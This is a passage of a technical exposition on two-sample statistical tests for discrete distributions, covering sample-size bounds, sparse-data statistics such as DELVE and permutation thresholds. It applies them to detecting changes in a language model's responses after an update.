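### How frequent categories hide changes in rare ones

Chan and colleagues also prove that no test can improve on this requirement by more than a constant factor. In the hardest cases, some categories are frequent and equally probable in both distributions, while the rest are rare and each appear in only one.

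Suppose 20,000 tokens share 90% of the probability equally, both before and after an update. Another 50,000 tokens share the remaining 10% before the update, and a different 50,000 share it afterwards, so the l1 distance between the two distributions is 0.2. With 21,700 responses per batch, each frequent token appears about once per batch on average and each rare token about 0.04 times.

If the system hadn't changed, about 90 rare tokens would appear in both batches. After the update, none can. But about 7,800 frequent tokens also appear in both batches, and that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 69. The observer can't exclude the frequent tokens from the count, because a token seen once in each batch could be rare or frequent. Losing 90 matches therefore lowers the count by only about 1.3 standard deviations, which is weak evidence of a change.

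The missing constants also matter a lot in this example. By a normal approximation, a test based on $Z$ with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this update only about 19% of the time with 21,700 responses per batch, but about 89% of the time with 50,000.

The same comparison explains the exponent $2/3$. If the number of rare categories is proportional to $k$ and their total probability is proportional to $\epsilon$, the expected number of missing matches is on the order of $m^2\epsilon^2/k$. The frequent categories produce the most noise when there are about $m$ of them, each expected about once per batch. The number of matches among them then varies by about $\sqrt m$. The missing matches are detectable only when $m^2\epsilon^2/k$ exceeds $\sqrt m$, which gives $m > k^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$.

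This argument covers only tests that use the number of matches, but a lower bound has to hold for every possible test. Batu and colleagues showed that the names of the categories don't help in the worst case. A test that works for every pair of distributions must also work if someone relabels the categories at random, so it can use only the fingerprint, a table of how many categories appeared $i$ times in one batch and $j$ times in the other.

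"Testing that distributions are close" (2000) claimed a lower bound on the order of $k^{2/3}$ samples, where $k$ is the number of categories, but the proof had gaps. Paul Valiant later proved the bound with new techniques. According to a footnote in the 2010 version, Warren Smith, one of the five original authors, wanted to replace the faulty proofs with his own but was outvoted 4–1.

The second term, $k^{1/2}/\epsilon^2$, applies even when the observer knows that one distribution is exactly uniform. Suppose the other gives half the categories probability $(1+\epsilon)/k$ each and the rest $(1-\epsilon)/k$ each. Two responses from it collide with probability $(1+\epsilon^2)/k$, compared with $1/k$ under the uniform distribution. Among the roughly $m^2/2$ pairs in a batch of $m$ responses, the expected excess is $m^2\epsilon^2/(2k)$ collisions, while the standard deviation of the collision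 count is about $m/\sqrt{2k}$. The excess is detectable only if $m$ is at least on the order of $\sqrt k/\epsilon^2$.

*Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) describes the sample complexity of closeness testing as well understood in all its parameters, so reducing the number of samples further requires changing the problem. The paper proposes testing whether two distributions differ in Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This test would not detect the update in the example above, because the two distributions assign the same set of probabilities to different tokens and therefore have equal entropy.

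### The l2 test and concentrated distributions

Dropping the denominator from $Z$ gives a test for l2 distance:

$$Z_2 = \sum_i \left[(X_i - Y_i)^2 - X_i - Y_i\right].$$

If batch sizes are again Poisson, the statistic's mean is $m^2$ times the squared l2 distance. The statistic equals 6 in the table of cities, so with $m = 10$ the estimated squared distance is $6/100 = 0.06$. Without the correction for chance, the estimate would have been 0.26.

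The number of responses the l2 test needs depends on how concentrated the distributions are, which Chan and colleagues measure by the probability $b$ that two responses from the same distribution fall in the same category. Detecting an l2 distance of $\epsilon_2$ takes on the order of $\sqrt b/\epsilon_2^2$ responses, with no direct dependence on $k$. The l2 test is therefore a good choice when the main concern is changes in common answers. It can also tolerate a small harmless difference with the same order of sample size, whereas tolerating one in l1 distance takes many more responses.

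An l2 test needs more samples to guarantee detection of an l1 distance, because an l1 distance of $\epsilon$ over $k$ categories guarantees an l2 distance of only $\epsilon/\sqrt k$. The number of samples required becomes $k\sqrt b/\epsilon^2$. For a uniform distribution over Llama 3's vocabulary, $b = 1/k$, so the test needs about 9,000 responses at $\epsilon = 0.2$. If one token has probability 0.5, $b$ is at least 0.25 and the test needs at least 1.6 million.

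Chan and colleagues found that combining an l2 test with a separate comparison of frequent categories reduced the number of samples needed only to $k^{2/3}/\epsilon^2$. They took this as a sign that an optimal l1 test needed a more direct approach. In *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2016) showed that the excess came from learning the probabilities of the frequent categories, not from the l2 test, and they found a way to avoid that step.

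Their method first draws $s$ extra responses from one system. A token that appears $a$ times among them is divided into $a+1$ artificial tokens, and each later occurrence goes to one of these at random. A token that appeared ten times becomes eleven tokens, each with an eleventh of the original probability. Dividing both distributions in the same way preserves the $\ell_1$ distance between them, but reduces the collision probability of the system that supplied the extra responses to at most $1/s$ on average.

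After this division, the l2 test needs about $k/(\sqrt s\,\epsilon^2)$ responses. Increasing $s$ reduces this number but requires more responses for the division itself. The two numbers are roughly equal when $s$ is about $k^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$, which gives the same bound as Chan and colleagues' statistic. If that value exceeds $k$, setting $s = k$ gives the other term, $k^{1/2}/\epsilon^2$.

### What a larger reference batch buys

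The two batches don't have to be the same size. Someone monitoring a system can collect a large reference batch once and compare many smaller batches with it. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, worked out the trade-off. If the reference batch has $m_1$ responses, where $m_1$ is at least the number required for equal batches, then up to constants the new batch needs

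$$m_2 \approx \max\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{m_1}\,\epsilon^2},\; \frac{\sqrt k}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

For the vocabulary example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, this gives the following sizes before constants:

| Reference batch | New batch |
|---|---|
| 21,700 | 21,700 |
| 50,000 | 14,300 |
| 128,256 | 9,000 |

Enlarging the reference batch beyond about $k$ responses doesn't further reduce the number needed in the new batch. Even an observer who knew the reference distribution exactly would need on the order of $\sqrt k/\epsilon^2$ responses in the worst case. By these figures, raising the reference batch from 21,700 to 128,256 responses reduces every later batch by about 12,800, and by the ninth batch the total reduction exceeds the number of responses added to the reference batch.

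Bhattacharya and Valiant proved their result only for $\epsilon$ above $k^{-1/12}$, which is about 0.38 for this vocabulary. The figures in the table therefore use the result of Diakonikolas and Kane, who removed that restriction. Their test takes the smaller number of responses from both systems, in addition to the reference batch.

The statistic needs new weights when the batches differ in size. Bhattacharya and Valiant use

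$$\sum_i \frac{(m_2X_i - m_1Y_i)^2 - (m_2^2X_i + m_1^2Y_i)}{X_i + Y_i},$$

which reduces to a multiple of $Z$ when $m_1 = m_2$. A category seen once still contributes nothing, whatever the batch sizes. The numerator is $m_2^2 - m_2^2 = 0$ if the single appearance is in the reference batch and $m_1^2 - m_1^2 = 0$ if it is in the new one.

They tried the statistic on English text, using the words that follow a given word in the Google Books collection. They took 1,000 occurrences of one word and between 50 and 1,000 of another, and repeated each comparison 200 times. The statistic clearly distinguished comparisons of a word with itself, such as two samples for "wolf", from comparisons of similar words, such as "wolf" and "fox". It also separated "grey" from "gray", whose uses differ mainly because spelling preferences have changed over time.

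The distance between the observed frequencies did not separate the pairs clearly, especially in small samples. In one comparison, Bhattacharya and Valiant limited the words following "fox" to the 100 most common. Over much of the range of sample sizes, the observed distance between "wolf" and this restricted "fox" was no different from the distance between two samples of "wolf", but the new statistic still distinguished them. These are distributions of the next word and so resemble those a language model produces, though the experiment did not involve one.

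The formal version of the test uses half of each sample to sort categories into frequent and rare. This simplifies the proof but wastes half the data, so Bhattacharya and Valiant advise against it in practice.

### The cost of higher confidence

The bounds so far guarantee a correct answer with probability $2/3$, which is too low for most monitoring. A simple remedy is to repeat the test on fresh data and take the majority answer. Reducing the error probability to $\delta$ this way multiplies the number of samples required by a factor proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$.

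Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, proved that a single larger test does better. Up to constants, the optimal requirement is

$$\frac{k^{2/3}\log^{1/3}(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{4/3}} + \frac{k^{1/2}\log^{1/2}(1/\delta) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The error probability $\delta$ bounds both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a difference of at least $\epsilon$. Where the first term dominates, reducing $\delta$ from one in three to one in a million multiplies the required number of samples by about 2.3, compared with about 12.6 for majority voting.

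Their test draws two batches from each system, with counts $X$ and $X'$ from the first system and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second. Let $D(A, B)$ be the sum, over all categories, of the absolute differences between two sets of counts $A$ and $B$. The test then computes

$$D(X, Y) + D(X', Y') - D(X, X') - D(Y, Y').$$

The last two terms measure how much batches from the same system differ, so the statistic's mean is zero when the systems are equal. Replacing any one response changes the total by at most a small fixed amount, so large chance deviations are very unlikely. As with $Z$, a category that appears only once contributes nothing. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the statistic of Chan and colleagues is also optimal at high confidence.

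Canonne and Sun (2022) gave a simpler proof with explicit constants, but the constants are far too large to use for planning. For the vocabulary example, their inequalities would require tens of millions of responses per batch, even for an error probability of one in three. Estimating both distributions directly would take fewer responses, so most of that figure comes from loose bounds in the proof. An analyst choosing a batch size should use the theory to see how the requirement scales, then simulate plausible changes to find the actual number.

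Two auditors may disagree even if they run a closeness test at higher confidence, because the test may give either answer when the true distance lies between 0 and $\epsilon$. *Replicable Distribution Testing* (2025) studies tests that must give the same answer on fresh samples with probability at least $1-\rho$, provided both runs use the same internal random choices. Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term of its lower bound on the sample size is $k^{2/3}/(\epsilon^{4/3}\rho^{2/3})$. If the runs may disagree at most 10% of the time, the factor $\rho^{-2/3}$ is about 4.6.

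### When the distribution is easier than the worst case

The worst case requires many frequent categories that each appear about once per batch. Many distributions don't have this shape. Diakonikolas and Kane designed a test whose requirement depends on the shape of the distribution, even though the observer doesn't know it in advance. The test sorts categories by how often they appear in a first sample, then compares the distributions within each group. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

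$$\min_{s>0}\left(s + \frac{k_s\,\lVert q_s\rVert_2}{\epsilon^2}\right) + \frac{\lVert q\rVert_{2/3}}{\epsilon^2}$$

responses from each system. Here $q_s$ contains only the categories with probability below $1/s$, $k_s$ is the number of them, and $\lVert q_s\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squared probabilities. The last term uses $\lVert q\rVert_{2/3} = (\sum_i q_i^{2/3})^{3/2}$, which is smaller when probability is concentrated in fewer categories.

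The requirement is about $\sqrt k/\epsilon^2$ if the distribution is roughly uniform, because no frequent categories can obscure a change. When fairly common categories hold nearly all of the probability, the last term dominates and vocabulary size matters much less.

Word frequencies fall between these cases. By Zipf's law, the $r$th most common word in a large body of text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/r$. If token probabilities followed this rule exactly over 128,256 tokens, the first two terms would balance at about 9,400 responses for $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the last term would be about 3,700. The larger of these is less than half the worst-case figure of 21,700, but constants and logarithmic factors could offset the saving in practice.

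The number of samples needed can fall much further when a few answers account for nearly all responses. Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions*, give an example with two common categories, which have probabilities $1/2$ and $1/2 - h$. The remaining probability $h$ is spread evenly over $m^4$ rare categories, where $m$ is the number of responses per batch. Their test can detect an l1 distance on the order of $1/\sqrt m + h$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 responses per batch and $h = 0.01$, that is about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even though there are $10^{16}$ rare categories.

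Testing is easy in this example because the rare categories have little total probability. If that total rises noticeably, the observer can detect the rise by counting the rare categories as one group. If it stays near 0.01, rearranging it among them adds at most about 0.02 to the l1 distance. Diakonikolas and Kane's bound doesn't account for this and gives no useful guarantee here.

Lam-Weil and colleagues combine four tests and reject equality if any one of them rejects it. The first checks for a large difference in any single category. The second compares the frequent categories, giving less weight to the most common. The third applies an l2 test to categories that did not appear in a separate part of the second sample, and the fourth compares the total number of responses in those categories.

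They also prove a lower bound for each shape of distribution that matches their test's performance up to logarithmic factors. The bound shows that comparing two unknown distributions can be harder than comparing one with a known reference, and that the extra difficulty comes from categories expected less than about once per batch. A test could weight these categories appropriately if their probabilities were known, but a batch in which most of them don't appear can't provide good estimates of those weights.

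## Test statistics with a known normal limit

The proofs behind closeness tests determine the rejection threshold only up to a constant. For example, Chan and colleagues reject equality when $Z$ exceeds $C\sqrt{\min(k,m)}$, for a large enough $C$ that they don't specify.

A safe value for $C$ can make the test useless. Suppose a system gives 10,000 equally likely responses and each batch contains 1,000 of them. The general bound on the variance of $Z$ is $2\min(k,m) = 2{,}000$. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given variance, then gives a threshold of 200 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the two batches instead come from systems that are each uniform over a different half of the 10,000 responses, the mean of $Z$ is only about 187, so the test would usually miss the largest difference possible. The standard deviation of $Z$ is only about 13 when the system is unchanged,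 so a threshold of 22 would be enough for the same false-alarm rate.

Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, simulated an l2 test with 50 categories and 50 observations per batch to measure how much the constant $C$ in the threshold matters. The false-alarm rate varied greatly with $C$ but, for a given $C$, was fairly stable across a range of power-law distributions. The threshold also depended on the true collision probability, which an analyst doesn't know.

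### Why Pearson's approximation fails

Pearson's test has a published threshold, taken from the chi-squared distribution, but that distribution has far too much variance for sparse data. In the example, about 1,810 different responses appear across the two batches, and about 1,640 of them appear only once, so they add no variance. The chi-squared distribution gives a standard deviation of 60 instead of the true 13, and its critical value corresponds to a threshold of about 99 for $Z$.

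Pearson's critical value makes both false alarms and detections extremely rare. Suppose an update eliminated half of the responses and doubled the probability of the rest, which is an l1 distance of 1. A threshold of 22 would detect this change about 95% of the time, while Pearson's critical value would detect it less than 0.1% of the time.

With unequal batches, the error can go the other way. Suppose a reference batch has 1,000 responses and a new batch has 100. A response seen only once adds 0.1 to Pearson's statistic if it falls in the reference batch and 10 if it falls in the new one. If half of all responses are common answers and half are unique, the statistic depends heavily on how many unique answers fall in the new batch. A normal approximation then puts the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at about 12%.

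Replacing the chi-squared distribution with a normal one isn't always safe either. Kim and colleagues simulated an l2 statistic with 100 observations per batch and 5, 100 or 10,000 equally likely categories, and the shape of its distribution differed for each number of categories. With 10,000 categories, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5 within each batch and 1 between the batches, so the statistic can take only a few values.

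Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, found similar problems when comparing 400 observations with a known power-law distribution over 1,000 categories. The classical chi-squared statistic had a huge variance and poor power, and its distribution was far from normal. A modified statistic had high power, although its distribution wasn't normal either. They argue that insisting on a normal limit excludes many cases in which good tests exist. Their companion paper, *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017), shows that one statistic of this type has a normal limit when the best test's error tends to zero, but not when $m$ is proportional to $\sqrt k$, where detection is only just possible.

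### Standardising the statistic for sparse data

Plunkett and Park (2017), in *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions*, compare their own test with one that Zelterman proposed in 1987. Zelterman subtracts the observed count from each squared deviation in Pearson's statistic:

$$\sum_{\text{batches}}\ \sum_j \frac{(\text{observed}_j - \text{expected}_j)^2 - \text{observed}_j}{\text{expected}_j}.$$

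The test then subtracts this sum's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated with the table's row and column totals held fixed. It compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

The subtraction fixes the problem with unequal batches, because a category seen once now contributes $-1$ whichever batch it falls in. Some algebra shows that the sum equals a constant multiple of the statistic Bhattacharya and Valiant published in 2015, minus the number of observed categories. With equal batches, the sum is $Z$ minus that number. Zelterman's test therefore uses essentially the same evidence as those later tests, but with a threshold an analyst can look up.

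According to Plunkett and Park, Zelterman's argument for normality requires $k$ and $m$ to grow at the same rate and every category to have a probability of order $1/k$. Expected counts can then be small but can't approach zero. Token probabilities in a language model are far too uneven to meet this condition.

Plunkett and Park instead standardise an estimate of the squared l2 distance. With equal batches, and with $T_j = X_j + Y_j$ as before, their statistic simplifies to

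$$W = \frac{\sum_j \left[(X_j-Y_j)^2 - T_j\right]}{\sqrt{2\sum_j T_j(T_j-1)}}.$$

The numerator is $Z_2$ from the previous section. The sum in the denominator is twice the number of matching pairs of responses in the two batches pooled together. For the earlier table of city names, the numerator is 6 and the denominator is $\sqrt{84}$, so $W$ is 0.65. The test is one-sided because a real difference tends to increase $W$. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.26, but ten answers per batch are too few for it to be reliable.

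The normal limit also supplies the constant missing from the sample requirement. If the l2 distance is $\epsilon_2$ and two responses from the same system match with probability $b$, the mean of $W$ is about $m\epsilon_2^2/(2\sqrt{2b})$. A 5% test has 80% power when this mean is about 2.5, which gives

$$m \approx \frac{7\sqrt b}{\epsilon_2^2}.$$

### When the normal limit applies

Plunkett and Park's theorem requires that the batches be of comparable size, that $mb$ not tend to zero, and that no category account for a fixed share of $\sum_j p_j^2$. For a uniform distribution, $b = 1/k$, so $m$ must grow at least as fast as $k$. In simulations that went beyond this range, with $k$ between 1,000 and 100,000 and as few as 100 observations per batch, the test's false-alarm rate at the 5% level was between 3.7% and 6.5%.

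The condition on dominant categories is a bigger problem for text. Probabilities proportional to $1/j$, as in Zipf's law, violate it because the most common category contributes about 61% of the sum of squared probabilities, however large the vocabulary is. Plunkett and Park incorrectly say that these probabilities satisfy all their conditions. The limiting distribution of $W$ is in fact skewed to the right. For exact Zipf frequencies over Llama 3's vocabulary, a rough calculation gives a tolerable false-alarm rate of about 6% at the 5% level, but a rate of about 1% at the 0.1% level, ten times too high. The simulations did not test this case, because they used probabilities proportional to $1/j^{0.45}$, a much flatter distribution.

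The choice between the two statistics depends on which categories change. These are some of Plunkett and Park's results at the 5% level:

| Change | $k$ | $m$ | Power of $W$ | Power of Zelterman's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category takes the probability of 100 others | 10,000 | 2,000 | 98% | 21% |
| Most and least common categories swap probabilities | 10,000 | 2,000 | 35% | 11% |
| 3,000 categories disappear | 10,000 | 2,000 | 89% | 91% |
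| 50 categories disappear | 2,000 | 8,000 | 48% | 83% |

Zelterman's test divides each category's squared difference by its expected count, which reduces the influence of common answers. $W$ omits this division, so it is better at detecting an answer that suddenly becomes common. Plunkett and Park describe Zelterman's advantage as slight and limited to some cases, but it is large in the last row.

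They also tried their test on word counts from two internet newsgroups, one about baseball and one about medicine, with 594 documents each and 16,214 different words. Every test gave a p-value of almost zero, but a p-value does not measure how different the groups are. They therefore used a neighbourhood test, whose null hypothesis allows the mean of $W$ to be as large as a chosen tolerance $\delta$. This test rejects only if $W$ exceeds the usual critical value plus $\delta$. They applied it to repeated samples of 50, 100 and 200 documents per group. As the samples grew, it became easier to distinguish comparisons between the two newsgroups from comparisons within one newsgroup.

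A monitoring team could use such a tolerance to ignore trivial changes, but the distance corresponding to a given $\delta$ depends on the batch size $m$. The mean of $W$ grows in proportion to $m$, so doubling $m$ halves the tolerated squared l2 distance.

### The DELVE test, step by step

Word counts raise another problem, because each response contains many words and responses vary in subject. *Testing High-dimensional Multinomials with Applications to Text Analysis* (Cai, Ke and Turner, 2023) introduces a test for such data called DELVE ("DE-biased and Length-adjusted Variability Estimator"). It compares any number of groups of documents, which in monitoring are batches of responses.

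Suppose document $i$ has $L_i$ words, of which $X_{ij}$ are word $j$. Cai and colleagues model these counts as $L_i$ independent draws from the document's own word distribution $\omega_i$. Let batch $b$ contain $m_b$ words in total, let $n$ be the number of words in all $B$ batches, and let $\mu_b$ be the batch's average word distribution, with longer documents weighted more:

$$\mu_b = \frac{1}{m_b}\sum_{i \in b} L_i\,\omega_i .$$

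The null hypothesis is that all the $\mu_b$ are equal. With $\mu$ as the average over all words, the variation between batches is

$$\rho^2 = \sum_{b=1}^{B} m_b\,\lVert \mu_b - \mu\rVert_2^2 ,$$

which is zero exactly when the null hypothesis is true.

The obvious estimate replaces $\mu_b$ and $\mu$ with the observed word frequencies $\hat\mu_b$ and $\hat\mu$. As in the earlier tests, chance differences make this estimate too large on average. For two batches of 1,000 words, each drawn from the same 10,000 equally likely words, the estimate has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the correction for chance has to be very accurate.

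The bias for word $j$ depends on $\omega_{ij}(1-\omega_{ij})$, the probability that, of two words drawn from document $i$, the first is word $j$ and the second is not. DELVE estimates this probability by the share of ordered word pairs in the document for which that is true, $X_{ij}(L_i - X_{ij})/[L_i(L_i-1)]$. Subtracting the estimated bias gives

$$\hat\rho^2 = \sum_j\sum_b\left[m_b(\hat\mu_{bj}-\hat\mu_j)^2 - \left(\frac{1}{m_b}-\frac1n\right)\sum_{i\in b}\frac{X_{ij}(L_i-X_{ij})}{L_i-1}\right],$$

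and the mean of $\hat\rho^2$ is exactly $\rho^2$.

The formula divides by $L_i - 1$, so every document needs at least two words. A one-word answer contains no pair of words from which to estimate the bias. If a probe asks for a single word, an analyst can treat the whole batch of answers as one document, as long as the answers are independent draws from the same distribution.

The variance estimate also comes from matching words. Let $C_{ih} = \sum_j X_{ij}X_{hj}$ be the number of matches between two different documents. Within one document, let $C_{ii} = \frac{L_i^2}{(L_i-1)^2}\sum_j X_{ij}(X_{ij}-1)$. Then

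$$V = 2\sum_b\left(\frac1{m_b}-\frac1n\right)^2\sum_{i,h\in b}C_{ih} + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{b\ne c}\ \sum_{i\in b,\,h\in c}C_{ih}.$$

The within-document term in the paper's main text has the wrong factor for document length, which would make $V$ far too small for long documents. The version here matches the appendix.

The test statistic is the ratio

$$\psi = \frac{\hat\rho^2}{\sqrt V},$$

and its distribution tends to a standard normal if the null hypothesis is true. A 5% test rejects when $\psi$ is above 1.645. To prove this, Cai and colleagues write $\hat\rho^2$ as a sum to which each successive word adds a term with mean zero, given the words before it. A central limit theorem for such sums applies as long as no few terms dominate.

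That proviso again causes difficulty under Zipf's law. For two batches, $\sum_j\mu_j^4$ must be negligible compared with $(\sum_j \mu_j^2)^2$, but under exact Zipf frequencies the ratio stays near 0.4. Removing very common words such as "the", as Cai and colleagues did before analysing real text, makes the normal approximation more plausible. The theory's other conditions are weaker than Plunkett and Park's. With word probabilities of order $1/k$, two batches need only be much larger than $\sqrt k$ words.

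Plunkett and Park's two-sample test already had a tractable null distribution, although Cai and colleagues say that earlier tests lacked one. When two large batches are each treated as a single document, $\psi$ and $W$ are nearly identical.

### The detection boundary

How well DELVE works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{\sum_b\lVert\mu_b\rVert_2^2}} .$$

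Under the conditions for the normal limit, DELVE's power tends to 1 if this ratio grows without bound. If the ratio tends to zero, the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 1 in the limit for any test, which is no better than guessing.

For two batches with average distributions $p$ and $q$ and $m$ words each, $\rho^2$ is $\frac m2\lVert p-q\rVert_2^2$. The detection boundary is then at

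$$\lVert p-q\rVert_2^2 \approx \frac{\max(\lVert p\rVert_2, \lVert q\rVert_2)}{m}, \text{ up to a constant factor.}$$

If the batches have different sizes, $1/m$ becomes $1/m_1 + 1/m_2$, so the smaller batch largely determines what the test can detect. With equal batches, the requirement is the same as for Chan and colleagues' l2 test.

This makes DELVE optimal for l2 distance. To target l1 distance, Cai and colleagues suggest weighting each word by the inverse of its estimated frequency, but estimating the weights would require many more words than $k$. This would rule out the sparse regime, where closeness tests are most useful. A change confined to a few words may also require a different method, such as higher criticism, which combines separate tests of each word.

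### Comparing many batches at once

DELVE can test a year of weekly batches for any difference with a single statistic, $\psi$, but its sensitivity depends on the pattern of change. With 52 batches of equal size, a permanent change halfway through the year makes the expected value of $\psi$ about 3.6 times what it would be in a test of one old batch against one changed batch. If only one week differs, the expected value is about 27% of that two-batch value, because the other 51 weeks add noise and almost no signal. An analyst worried about brief faults would do better to compare individual weeks, correcting for multiple comparisons.

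At the other extreme, each document can be its own batch. The null hypothesis is then that all documents share one word distribution. Cai and colleagues use the test this way to check whether a collection of texts contains more than one topic.

### When responses differ within a batch

DELVE doesn't assume that the documents in a batch share a word distribution. This is useful for text because answers about medicine and programming use different words even when the system hasn't changed. If both batches contain answers to the same prompts in the same proportions, and the answers to each prompt have the same word distribution and length in both, then the batches have the same average word distribution and the null hypothesis is true.

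This guarantee is limited, however, because the null hypothesis concerns the particular documents collected, not the system that produced them. Suppose a system writes about one of two topics at random, and each topic has its own 500 equally likely words. Two batches of 100 responses, with 200 words per response, will usually contain the topics in slightly different proportions. DELVE treats this as a real difference between the batch averages. On average, $\psi$ would be about 4.5, and a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm in more than half of comparisons even though the system had not changed.

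The model also treats the words within each document as independent draws, but words in real sentences depend on one another. Cai and colleagues suggest counting short word sequences as one possible extension.

### DELVE on simulated and real text

In the simulations, Cai and colleagues generated 50 documents of 10 to 20 words each. With a vocabulary of 100 words and five groups, the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis was reasonably close to normal over 2,000 datasets. The fit was slightly worse with a vocabulary of 300 words and 50 groups. The false-alarm rate of the 5% test was at most 5% in all three settings, and power rose towards 1 as the signal-to-noise ratio increased.

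They also compared a likelihood ratio test with DELVE+, a variant that enlarges the variance estimate when $\hat\rho^2$ is positive to avoid extremely small p-values. The likelihood ratio test had the benefit of an ideal threshold found by simulation. DELVE+ was clearly more powerful with a vocabulary of 200 words, but the likelihood ratio test was slightly better with 10.

In another simulation, the statistic without the bias correction failed to separate equal groups from unequal ones. Cai and colleagues conclude that the correction is critical for power as well as for the normal limit. The evidence about power is mixed. Their worked example understates $\rho^2$ by a factor of the vocabulary size. With the correct value, the uncorrected statistic still increases on average when the distributions differ. For two single-document batches of equal size, the uncorrected squared distance differs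 from $Z_2/m^2$ only by the constant $2/m$, so the correction can't affect power if the threshold comes from a permutation test.

The first data analysis used abstracts published in four statistics journals between 2003 and the first half of 2012. Cai and colleagues treated each abstract as its own group and tested whether all of an author's abstracts had the same word distribution. DELVE+ averaged 4.52 across authors, so the test usually rejects that hypothesis even for one person's writing on related subjects. The most prolific author, with 82 papers, had a value above 20. When the researchers divided that author's abstracts by period, those from 2004 and 2005 stood out, and the researchers found on reading them that they focused mainly on bandwidth selection.

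The second analysis used Amazon reviews of films and other video products. The mean score among the 500 most-reviewed titles was 19.97. For one *Harry Potter* film, reviews with two, three and four stars used similar language, while reviews of *Night of the Living Dead* split into two groups, those with one or two stars and those with three to five.

Cai and colleagues interpret higher scores as greater diversity. Since scores rise with the number of papers, they suggest that senior authors write more varied abstracts. But the score measures the strength of evidence, which also increases with the amount of text. If two authors' abstracts are equally varied and equally long, the author with 80 papers should score about twice as high as the author with 20. Comparing changes in two AI systems by their p-values or $\psi$ scores has the same problem, because the system with more responses will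 tend to look as if it changed more.

### Permutation thresholds

A permutation test takes its threshold from reshuffled batches, so it works even if the statistic isn't normal. At the 5% level, for example, it rejects if the original value is among the largest 5%. If the responses are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for any statistic and any batch size. Independent responses from an unchanged distribution are exchangeable.

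This guarantee holds under Zipf's law, with expected counts near zero, and with unequal batches. Reshuffling whole responses instead of individual words also solves the two-topic problem above, because each reshuffle then produces the same kind of chance variation in topics as the original sampling did. With fixed prompts, the analyst should reshuffle responses separately within each prompt.

For some years it was unclear whether permutation calibration reduced power. In 2017 Balakrishnan and Wasserman pointed out that the optimality proofs applied to tests with loose theoretical thresholds, not to the permutation tests people would run in practice. Kim and colleagues answered much of this question by proving that Chan and colleagues' statistic keeps its optimal sample requirement with a permutation threshold, up to constants, when the counts follow Poisson distributions. They proved a similar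 result for an l2 statistic with fixed batches of any sizes, and for a weighted version that achieves the optimal rate for l1 distance but sets aside part of the data to choose the weights.

A statistic can perform poorly even with a valid threshold. Balakrishnan and Wasserman used permutation thresholds in simulations with 400 categories, and enlarged one batch from 200 observations to 2,000 while keeping the other at 200. The chi-squared statistic, in Bhattacharya and Valiant's version for unequal batches, could lose power as the batch grew. The simple l1 distance between observed frequencies did not have this problem, and its power came close to that of a test that knew the reference distribution.

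The main disadvantage of permutation is computing time. There are usually too many possible divisions to try them all, so analysts use a random selection. With 999 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is small enough for one comparison at the 5% level, and the test takes little time with simple counts. A monitoring system that tests thousands of prompts every day may need a level of one in a million, and therefore about a million reshuffles per test, while $W$ or $\psi$ requires a single calculation. But the normal approximation is least accurate for text at such extreme p-values. One compromise is to screen with the normal threshold and run a long permutation test on the comparisons it flags.

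## Finding a change confined to a few categories

An update can change how often a system uses a handful of words without changing the rest of its language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company counted these words because a safety researcher had noticed a few of them and asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. An outside observer comparing two batches of responses would not know which of several thousand words to count.

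"Sparse" can describe either the data or the change. Closeness tests are built for sparse data, with few observations per category. In the goblin case the change is sparse, because few categories differ, however many observations each has. Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other. For example, two batches may contain hundreds of occurrences of every word and still differ in only five of them.

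### Why a sum over all categories misses the change

Suppose two batches each contain about 60,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000, so a typical word appears about a dozen times per batch. An update between the batches makes five stock words more common, and their combined count rises from 19 in the first batch to 125 in the second.

Pearson's statistic and $Z$ both add a contribution from every word. The five stock words contribute about 75 to $Z$. The other 4,995 contribute nothing on average, but their sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 98. The update therefore raises $Z$ by only three quarters of a standard deviation, and a test at the 5% level would detect this shift about one time in five.

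Fisher's method, which computes a p-value for each category and adds up their logarithms, can also miss a change confined to a few categories. Kipnis (2021), in *Unification of Rare/Weak Detection Models*, proves that this sum has no power in the limit when fewer than about $\sqrt k$ categories change and each change is only moderately large.

The opposite approach uses only the smallest p-value. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the number of categories. With 5,000 words, a word needs a p-value below 0.00001 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the five stock words has one that low.

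### The higher criticism test

Higher criticism falls between these approaches. It compares the number of categories that have small p-values with the number expected by chance. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin published the method in 2004, and Donoho and Kipnis adapted it to two batches of counts in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020).

The first step is an exact binomial test for each category. If category $j$ has the same probability in both batches, and the batches are of equal size, each of its $T_j = X_j + Y_j$ appearances is equally likely to fall in either one. The p-value is

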